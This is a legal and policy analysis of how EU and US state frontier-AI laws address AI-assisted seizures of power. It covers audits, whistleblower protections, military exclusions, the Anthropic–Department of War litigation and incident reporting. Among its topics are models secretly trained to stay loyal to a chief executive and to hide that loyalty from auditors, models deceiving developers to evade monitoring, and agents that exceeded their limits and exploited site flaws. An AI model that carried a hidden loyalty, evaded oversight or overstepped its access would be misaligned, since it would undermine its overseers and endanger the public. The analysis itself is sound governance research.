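The state laws similarly require frameworks to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Whether this restrains the chief executive depends on who can authorise a change. If the framework requires two named officials to approve every change to a model's weights, a chief executive who orders a change alone acts without authorisation, and the company has broken its own framework. But he breaks no rule if the framework allows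 him to approve changes himself.

A leader seeking power could also rewrite the framework to remove the two-person rule. If the change was material, the company would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Outsiders would eventually learn that the rule was gone, but 30 days may be long enough to alter a model.

"Lawlessness", which the Code lists among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, differs because it concerns the model's conduct. A model that refused unlawful orders from everyone, including the chief executive, would restrain him even if no colleague did. A signatory testing for this would need to include orders from its own leadership, since a secretly loyal model might refuse an ordinary user and obey the chief executive. The Code doesn't require that particular test. The chief executive could also have the model retrained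 after it passed, so the test would need to cover the version he uses.

### What auditors could find

Illinois requires an outside audit that has no equivalent in California or New York, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

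The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This could reveal that a chief risk officer has no power to refuse the chief executive anything. The auditor must also report material departures from the framework, so the audit could reveal that the weights were changed without the required approval.

The audit still mainly covers compliance with the framework and the act's other transparency duties. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for that task, but the act doesn't expressly mention a model's weights or training data. A company with no rule on secret loyalties could argue that an auditor doesn't need to look for them. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and it may require auditors to work on its premises and may limit their notes. It must publish the report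 within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and security information. The act entitles the state only to a redacted copy, so officials might never see the full text of an accurate finding about the chief executive.

In the hidden-objective experiment that Forethought cites, auditors with access to the training data found the objective and those without it did not. The position paper on secret loyalties also reports that questioning a model is not enough. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that auditors can find some hidden loyalties if they have enough access, but it offers no method that reliably shows a model has none. Researchers planted the loyalties in these experiments, so the results reveal little about a loyalty that a much more capable AI had designed to escape detection.

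The Code gives outside evaluators better access than Illinois gives auditors. Where appropriate, they should receive relevant training data, the model's internal activations, the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to work, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks. But a signatory can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The evaluators also test for the systemic risks that the signatory has identified, so if it has set power concentration aside, they may have no reason to check whether the model is loyal to its chief executive. The required evaluation takes place before a model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never receive one.

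### Whistleblowers whose concern falls outside the definition

Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. For example, an engineer might discover training examples that reward a model for obeying the chief executive instead of its user, and want to report them.

California's AI law protects a whistleblower only if she is a "covered employee", meaning that her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who prepares training data might not. A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so she would be protected if she reasonably feared that the model would help kill more than 50 people and turned out to be wrong. This protection does not apply if she expects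 a bloodless takeover.

She may also report any violation of the act, even without a catastrophe. Her report is protected if the chief executive ignored the framework's rule on changing weights, or if the company made a materially false statement about following that rule, even if nobody would ever be hurt. A detailed framework therefore restrains executives and also protects employees, who would have little to report under a vague one.

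When neither ground applies, she must rely on general whistleblower law, which also protects colleagues who are not covered employees. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected breaches of state or federal law to the authorities. This would include reporting evidence of a plot to overthrow the government, which is a crime, but might not include reporting evidence of a secret loyalty alone, because inserting one into a model may be legal.

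New York's AI act has no whistleblower section, but an employee there may still be better protected in this situation. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois also cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and they set no minimum number of casualties. An employee would still have to argue that a bloodless coup endangers public safety, but could point to what a government without courts or elections might do next.

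California protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not those who go to a newspaper. If the chief executive is working with the head of the federal government, the state attorney general may be the only safe outside recipient on that list.

Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every quarter, they must share its reports with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This exception protects an engineer who names the chief executive. But if she reports that somebody has tampered with the training data and doesn't yet know who, the chief executive will receive her report too.

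California backs these rights with remedies. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these remedies. Its AI act creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so a dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the general whistleblower law.

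In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report infringements of the AI Act. A false Model Report could be an infringement, but a loyalty in a model that the Act doesn't cover would not be. The directive works through the laws of the member states, so it would do little for an engineer dismissed in San Francisco. The Code mentions a promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting considered the existing protections too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission opened in November 2025.

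All of these protections depend on an employee being there to notice what is happening. In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI. The protections would be most useful before then, while he still needs people who can refuse to help him and report what he asked them to do.

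## Military, national-security and government exclusions

A head of government could stay in office unlawfully with the help of AI systems that simply follow orders, even if the company behind them has no secret plan. Even if the definitions of systemic and catastrophic risk covered such a self-coup, the laws' exclusions for armies, security services and governments might still put it outside their scope.

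### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves the member states' competence over national security. It also excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor carries out the work.

Recital 24 explains what "exclusively" means. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, although an army may use it for military purposes without following the Act's rules. If a system built for an army is later used for other purposes, such as law enforcement or public security, the Act applies to that use, even if it is temporary.

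Many of the AI systems that would carry out a government's orders would therefore remain within the Act. Systems that process tax returns or issue permits do civilian work, regardless of who bought them. A drone that guards a border falls outside the Act, but if the head of government sends it to clear protesters from a square, it is arguably doing public security work, which the Act covers.

This offers little protection in practice. The recital makes whoever changes the system's use responsible for compliance, and here that is the government carrying out the self-coup. That government will also claim that the protesters threaten national security. The Court of Justice does not simply accept such claims. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that EU law still applied when a state required telecoms companies to give data to its security agencies. But such a ruling would probably come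 long after the protests had ended.

### A commercial model inside a military system

The exclusion refers to AI systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk apply to providers of general-purpose models. Article 2 separately excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, so the legislators could have named models in this exclusion too. The European Commission's Code keeps the distinction by applying its safety chapter to providers of models "and not AI systems".

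If a company sells one model to banks, hospitals and an army, the Act is most naturally read as excluding the army's system while leaving the company's duties for the model in place. Under the Code, signatories should also consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate a model. A duty to assess what a model might do in an army's hands does not restrict how the army uses it, so a company would have a weak objection if it argued that considering military software lets the Act regulate indirectly what it excludes.

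A model made only for governments is harder to classify. If the company develops it from a commercial model, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the two count as one model, so the duties should continue. If the company trains it from scratch for one army, a court might hesitate to regulate the model when the weapon containing it is excluded. The Act may therefore have less effect on the models most essential to armies than on other models.

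### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

The California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York and Illinois have almost identical exclusions. The exclusion doesn't extend to state or foreign governments, so it doesn't apply when an AI system obeys a governor or a foreign prime minister.

The exclusion also changes little for lawful military force, most of which would fail the conduct test anyway because it isn't murder or assault. It matters more for cyberattacks and for expert help with nuclear and other listed weapons, which the statute covers whether or not they are crimes.

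An order to keep a president in office after his term has ended is unlawful, so the exclusion does not cover the risk of a model obeying it. The company can't rely on its contract being lawful, because the harm comes from the order. The risk must still pass the harm and conduct tests, and it probably fails them if the president personally directs the systems.

Lawfulness is hard to judge while events are happening. Suppose a president loses an election, claims that foreign hackers corrupted the count, and orders the army's AI systems to seize the voting machines and close the Capitol. His attorney general has written an opinion that emergency powers allow this, and a court rejects the opinion three weeks later. Until then, the federal government's official position is that the order is lawful, even though the president appointed the attorney general who approved it. The president's case becomes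 much weaker at noon on January 20, when the Constitution ends his term, but the systems may have done what he needed by then.

In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the US Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Courts today may defer less to the president, but they still need time to rule.

The three statutes don't specify whose view of lawfulness counts. The sensible reading is that a court's eventual view does. A developer can't know that view during a crisis, and may not even know that the order exists. But it must assess the risk much earlier, when it only has to ask whether officials might foreseeably use the model unlawfully. It could then test how the model responds when a president and a court give it conflicting instructions, without deciding which of them would be right. Getting developers to report the risk candidly may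 be harder, since few companies would want to tell a state regulator that their largest customer might attempt a self-coup.

### National-security redactions

California lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so developers there can expect similar latitude.

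The redaction clause covers only published documents and does not expressly apply to the confidential summaries of internal risks that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, federal secrecy law would stop a company from giving classified details to state officials who lack clearance. The state attorney general may also pass a protected employee's report to the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to national security. In a self-coup, the warning could therefore reach the officials it is about.

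Measure 7.7 of the Code allows redactions in Model Reports where national-security law requires them, and it isn't limited to European laws. An American company might therefore have to withhold from the AI Office how a classified customer uses its model, which the office would need to know in the case of the compliant machine.

The Code does require signatories to describe in their frameworks whether, and by what process, governments influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. The AI Office should therefore be able to learn whether a defence ministry could overrule a company's safety staff.

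### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 5 requires states to adopt measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. This wording describes a self-coup more directly than anything in the AI Act or the state laws.

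The convention has two exclusions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and the state's own "democratic institutions and processes". A government that used its security service to cancel an election could not meet that condition. The exclusion for national defence has no such condition, so the same government might avoid the convention by using the army and calling the operation defence.

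Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains no equivalent condition for either purpose. However, the Commission can enforce the AI Act against companies, while the convention relies mainly on states to report on themselves, and a government carrying out a self-coup is unlikely to report it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, shows what can happen when a developer tries to set its own limits on government use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

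The department had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

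On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats implied Anthropic was both essential to national security and a danger.

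Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

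### Two courts, two results

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the government's action, according to the court | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
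| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the California ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to the models once the department deployed them. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that the company would sabotage its product. She also struck down the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

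The appeals court in Washington applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority required no hostile intent, only that Anthropic's training could constrain the department's operations, even though the company couldn't alter a deployed model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California court had given the same episode little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

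On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

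### What the dispute shows about developers' limits

The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual prohibitions and could not see the department's prompts. If officials had used Claude to identify a president's opponents, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak or from the department itself. A contract can give a developer grounds to complain afterwards, but it would not have stopped the model from complying.

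Forethought recommends training models to refuse unlawful orders, a safeguard that would not depend on what the developer knows. The Washington ruling puts this safeguard at some legal risk. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude not to perform functions the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary". A department could describe refusal training in the same way.

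A developer could argue that a contract for all lawful uses doesn't authorise unlawful ones, so a model that refuses only unlawful uses still provides everything the customer bought. That is a good argument when the illegality is plain. In a disputed case, though, the model would have to decide what was lawful, and the department could call every mistaken refusal an operational failure. The safest course for a developer would be to agree with the department in advance on what the model will refuse and write this into the contract, if the department is willing.

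A single developer also has little bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a warning in Judge Karen Henderson's dissent that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If so, the ruling discourages other companies from setting any limits.

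The government's powers over suppliers also have a good use. The memorandum behind the designation described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. There was no evidence that Claude did, but the description fits the chief executive's model, and an army that suspected a model had a secret loyalty would need to be able to remove the supplier quickly. A narrower reading of the Washington statute might still allow this, because secretly training a model to obey somebody else looks much more like sabotage than openly insisting on a contract term.

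### The case for the exclusions

The first argument for the exclusions is that lawmakers lacked the legal power to regulate these areas. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and American states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. Without the exclusions, a court might have struck down parts of these laws.

Secrecy is a second reason for the exclusions. An army can't let a civilian regulator read how its weapons select targets, and a published risk assessment could reveal the weapons' weaknesses to an enemy.

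Armies also need to know that their tools will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Washington majority shared this concern and wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

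These arguments are convincing for operational decisions but weaker as a reason to leave military customers out of a developer's risk assessment. A developer can test before delivery whether its model would help suspend a legislature, without learning any military secret or limiting any lawful operation. The state-law exclusions are compatible with a duty to assess this risk because they cover only lawful activity, and so is Article 2(3) if its exclusion is confined to systems.

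### Consent from the legislature

If neither the supplier nor the head of government should decide alone, the legislature is the obvious alternative. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal would require the president to get Congress's consent to use certain types of AI in sensitive areas of government. If such a law had existed in 2026, Congress would have decided whether the department could use AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic would have had less reason to insist on its own terms, and the department could not have complained that a company was overruling elected officials.

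The proposal bans deployment by default, so the president has to persuade Congress before he can begin. If deployment were lawful by default, he could veto any attempt to stop it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress couldn't avoid this by reserving a power to block deployment itself, because the US Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can veto executive decisions only by passing a law that goes to the president for signature.

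Congress could attach conditions to its approval of obedient AI systems. Besides the safeguards that procurement rules could impose, it might require that people fill certain posts in the chain of command. Members could review the secret parts of a plan in closed session, as the intelligence committees already do with covert operations.

Congressional consent would work less well if the president's party controlled both houses and supported whatever he asked for. The problem is greater in parliamentary systems, where a prime minister normally commands a majority, so a country such as Britain might need to require some opposition votes. Officials can also depart gradually from the plan Congress approved once the systems are in place. A time limit on each approval would force the president to return to Congress and explain what had changed.

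The definition of a major deployment would also need care, because a ministry could acquire much the same capability through hundreds of small purchases of commercial software, none large enough to need approval. Congress could close that gap by basing the threshold on the work that AI takes over, such as commanding troops or deciding whom the police investigate, rather than on the size of the contract.

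## Whether an attempted seizure of power must be reported as an incident

A developer may learn of a plot before any court or legislature does, because the plotters are typing their plans into its model. The AI Act and the three state laws all require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but nearly all of these duties begin only once harm has occurred. A company that discovers a plot before then will usually not have to report it.

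### Serious incidents under European law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any one of these results:

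- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention systemic risk, so a provider that has ruled out power concentration as a systemic risk must still report a coup that its model helped bring about, if the coup had one of these results.

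The European Commission's Code adds deadlines that run from when a signatory learns its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. This makes it easier to show that the model was responsible, but there must still be some harm.

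The five-day rule goes beyond the Act's definition, which doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. It would probably apply to the stolen election as soon as the company discovered that its model had broken into the vote-counting computers. A company could object that a breach that causes none of the four results isn't a serious incident, because the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions.

### Critical safety incidents under the state laws

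The California Legislature's law gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their alteration or theft
- death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model
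- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it

Only the last can occur before any harm is done. It might cover the chief executive's model if the model hid its loyalty from the company's safety staff. But the chief executive could argue that a model that obeys him isn't deceiving the developer. The company would also have to report its own leader.

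The New York State Senate's text lists the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. That period can begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislators persuaded her to accept the stricter rule.

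The Illinois General Assembly also set the reporting deadline at 72 hours after a company forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and it requires companies to notify both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The duties in both states begin on January 1, 2027.

### A plot discovered in time

Suppose a developer finds that a user has spent three weeks using its model to plan a bloodless takeover of a European government. The conversations cover which ministries to occupy, which officers might join, and what to broadcast the next morning. The developer closes the account, and nobody has acted on the plan.

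| Regime | Deadline | Must the developer report the plot? | If the takeover later succeeds without bloodshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Without undue delay | No, unless the planning itself broke EU law protecting fundamental rights | Probably yes |
| The Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under the Act, or if the planning included a serious cyber breach | Probably yes, within 15 days |
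| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life | No | No |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life | No | No |

New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief rule applies only when the developer believes that an incident "has occurred", so even certainty that the user will try to seize power next week doesn't trigger it.

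California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if it learns that someone could soon die or be badly hurt because of a critical safety incident. The rule covers future danger, but only if a critical safety incident has already happened, and here none has. One could argue that any attempt to occupy ministries puts lives at risk, however peaceful the plan, but that risk alone would not trigger the rule. The rule shortens the deadline for reporting some incidents and doesn't add a new kind of incident. It could apply if plotters had stolen a model's weights, used the stolen model to injure a guard, and were about to attack a barracks with it.

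### What the Code's "near miss" adds

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The foiled plot fits this definition well, since the takeover would probably have infringed fundamental rights.

The Code doesn't require a separate report of a near miss. When a company reports a serious incident, however, it must describe any patterns connected to that incident, and the Code gives data on near misses as an example. If a second group later used the model to carry out a similar plan, the company's report should mention the first group. The company can leave this out of its initial report, because the Code requires it only in later updates.

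The near miss could also lead the company to reconsider the risk. Signatories must take into account what they find when monitoring a released model, and may have to broaden their assessment or repeat it in full. The AI Office might then learn of the plot from an updated Model Report, though probably too late to stop it.

A company may also wrongly believe it has foiled the plot. The user still has three weeks of plans and can continue with another company's model. Neither company has to warn the other, and the first can't know whether it has recorded a near miss or the beginning of a coup.

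### The fundamental-rights trigger

In the EU, a bloodless takeover is most likely to qualify as a reportable incident if it infringes Union obligations that protect fundamental rights, because this ground requires no deaths or damage. If the officers' coup succeeded in a member state, the junta would soon break such obligations. The Court of Justice held in *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (2018) that EU law requires member states to keep their courts independent, so dismissing the judges who opposed the coup would probably count as an infringement.

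This trigger could sometimes apply before a takeover. EU data-protection law, which exists partly to protect fundamental rights, largely prohibits people from compiling records of others' political opinions. If the user had the model sort several thousand named officers by their loyalty to the government, the planning itself might have infringed that law.

The first limit on the trigger is scale. The European Commission's draft guidance treats infringements as reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A successful coup would meet this standard, but a list of 30 officers probably wouldn't. The draft expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models, so it is only an indication of how the Commission might read the same words in that duty.

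The infringement must also be of Union law. Cancelling a national election violates the country's constitution, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they implement Union law. A coup in the United States might break no Union obligation, even if it badly damaged the European market.

A company could also dispute causation. Under the draft guidance, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The company could say that competent officers would have succeeded without its model. The draft also excludes harm from misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable, though a signatory that has considered power concentration under the Code would find it hard to call a coup unforeseeable.

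### Duties outside AI law

Older laws may require a warning when the AI laws do not. Under section 138 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who credibly learns of planned high treason while it can still be prevented commits a crime if they fail to report it in time. High treason includes attempts to overthrow the constitutional order by the threat of force, so a coup can qualify even if nobody uses force. An employee in Germany who read the conversations and believed the plan was serious might have to report it, whatever the AI Act required of the company.

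EU law can also require a company to report a crime that hasn't happened yet. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, providers of hosting services must promptly tell the authorities when they suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely to take place. It is unsettled, though, whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, and a bloodless plot might not qualify.

### How authorities have applied the duties in 2026

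The Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the form to November 4, 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it uses the same deadlines as the Code. Providers that haven't signed the Code therefore have some guide to what counts as "undue delay" under the Act.

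The best-known cases of 2026 concerned AI agents that acted outside their limits. In September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German wiki as their own noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which had tried to exploit security flaws in the site. A company can therefore file a report when nobody has died, but the Commission didn't say whether the Act required OpenAI to file this one.

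Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the rules, but added that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholar Herbosch (2026) considers that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. If it is unclear whether companies must report actual security breaches, they are unlikely to treat an abandoned political plot as reportable.

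Outsiders cannot yet see how California applies its rules. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until January 1, 2027. Even then, it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies have sometimes disclosed political misuse without being required to. In May 2024, OpenAI announced it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that had used its models and were run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

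These disclosures show that developers can detect some political misuse and will publicise it. But all three concerned propaganda or surveillance, not a plot to take over a government. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell how many they leave out. An American company would have much more to lose by exposing its own country's defence ministry than by exposing a foreign state or an obscure contractor, and a chief executive who was plotting a coup would not disclose it.

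A public report is also a poor warning, because it often appears months after a company has closed the accounts. To stop a plot, the company would have to contact the police. American law lets communications providers disclose users' messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. If that law covers chatbots, which is uncertain, a plan for a bloodless coup might not meet this condition, and the company would then need another ground for disclosure, such as the user's consent to its terms.

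### Early warning against privacy and over-reporting

Early reports of attempted coups would be especially useful, since a government that has already fallen can't act on a warning. An authority that received reports from several developers could also connect attempts that each developer saw only in part. The Commission's draft guidance describes incident reporting as an early warning system, but requires a report only after actual harm has occurred.

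Most people who discuss coups with a chatbot are not planning one. They include novelists, students, war game designers and opposition activists preparing a general strike. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company with 500 million users wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them each year and also catches five real plots. If it reported them all, it would send the authorities 5,000 false reports and five true ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the false ones, but only by reading people's political conversations.

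A company would also have reason to report too much, because it can face a penalty for missing an incident but not, under these laws, for reporting an innocent user in good faith. The Commission warns in its draft guidance that, without a filter for seriousness, authorities could receive a stream of reports that require no action.

The reports could also help an incumbent stay in power. California may pass incident reports to the governor and the federal government, and New York's office may share them with other government bodies. If the law covered suspected plots, a president attempting a self-coup could receive details of the opposition's plans to stop him. The state laws require reports to contain only basic facts and a short statement, while the Code eventually requires the inputs that led to the incident. Those might include the user's messages, subject to redaction under EU law.

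These dangers are a strong reason not to make companies report every user who seems to be planning a seizure of power, but a much weaker objection to regular near-miss reports that leave out names and conversations. A regulator could learn from such reports that attempts were becoming more common, or that one model was unusually likely to help, without learning who had asked. The police would still need identities to stop a particular plot, and a company could provide them under ordinary criminal law when the plan was specific and the user seemed able to carry it out.

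New York may be able to introduce such figures without amending its statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the new office may adopt additional reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". A rule on near misses would fit that purpose. However, a company could argue that the rule must still concern catastrophic risks, which would exclude most plans for a bloodless takeover.

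## Constitutional objections to US laws that name political power

A state that added seizure of power to its list of catastrophic risks would probably have to defend the change in court. A developer could argue that the law forces it to express political opinions, in breach of the First Amendment, or that the law is unconstitutionally vague. The strength of these objections depends on what the law requires. It could require a company to assess whether its model might help with a coup, to publish the assessment, or to make the model refuse to help. California, New York and Illinois already impose versions of the first two duties for other risks, but they let companies choose their own safeguards. Since none of the three laws names seizure of power, the relevant precedents are cases about clinics, social media and children's privacy.

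### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, and most lenient toward laws that require a business to tell its customers plain facts.

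The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost their cases, but he didn't mention that they would still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

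In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion is highly controversial. It held, by five votes to four, that the clinics would probably win their challenge. The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

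These cases suggest that the form of a disclosure matters. A developer is stating a fact about its product when it reports that its model helped simulated plotters forge election results in 40 of 100 trials, but it is giving an opinion on a political question if it has to say whether the model endangers democracy.

### Publishing an assessment

The closest precedent on publication is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The case concerned a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined certain categories of content, including extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they had done about those posts. A company that left out required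 information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

California called the law a transparency measure and pointed out that companies without a policy on extremism didn't have to adopt one. The trial judge agreed and applied *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed because a company that explains what it counts as disinformation reveals its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It applied strict scrutiny and suggested that the state could have asked for less, such as whether a company moderated a category but not how it defined that category. California did not argue that its law could survive strict scrutiny. The state settled with X in February 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out* reports that the final judgment in March permanently barred the state from enforcing the category reporting requirement.

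A law requiring a company to publish its definition of "undermining democracy" would face much the same objection. But the judges did not decide whether California could make companies publish their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them. They also distinguished California's law from disclosure laws in Texas and Florida that did not single out controversial categories. A state would therefore be safer asking for the results of specified tests than for a company's view of what counts as a threat to democracy.

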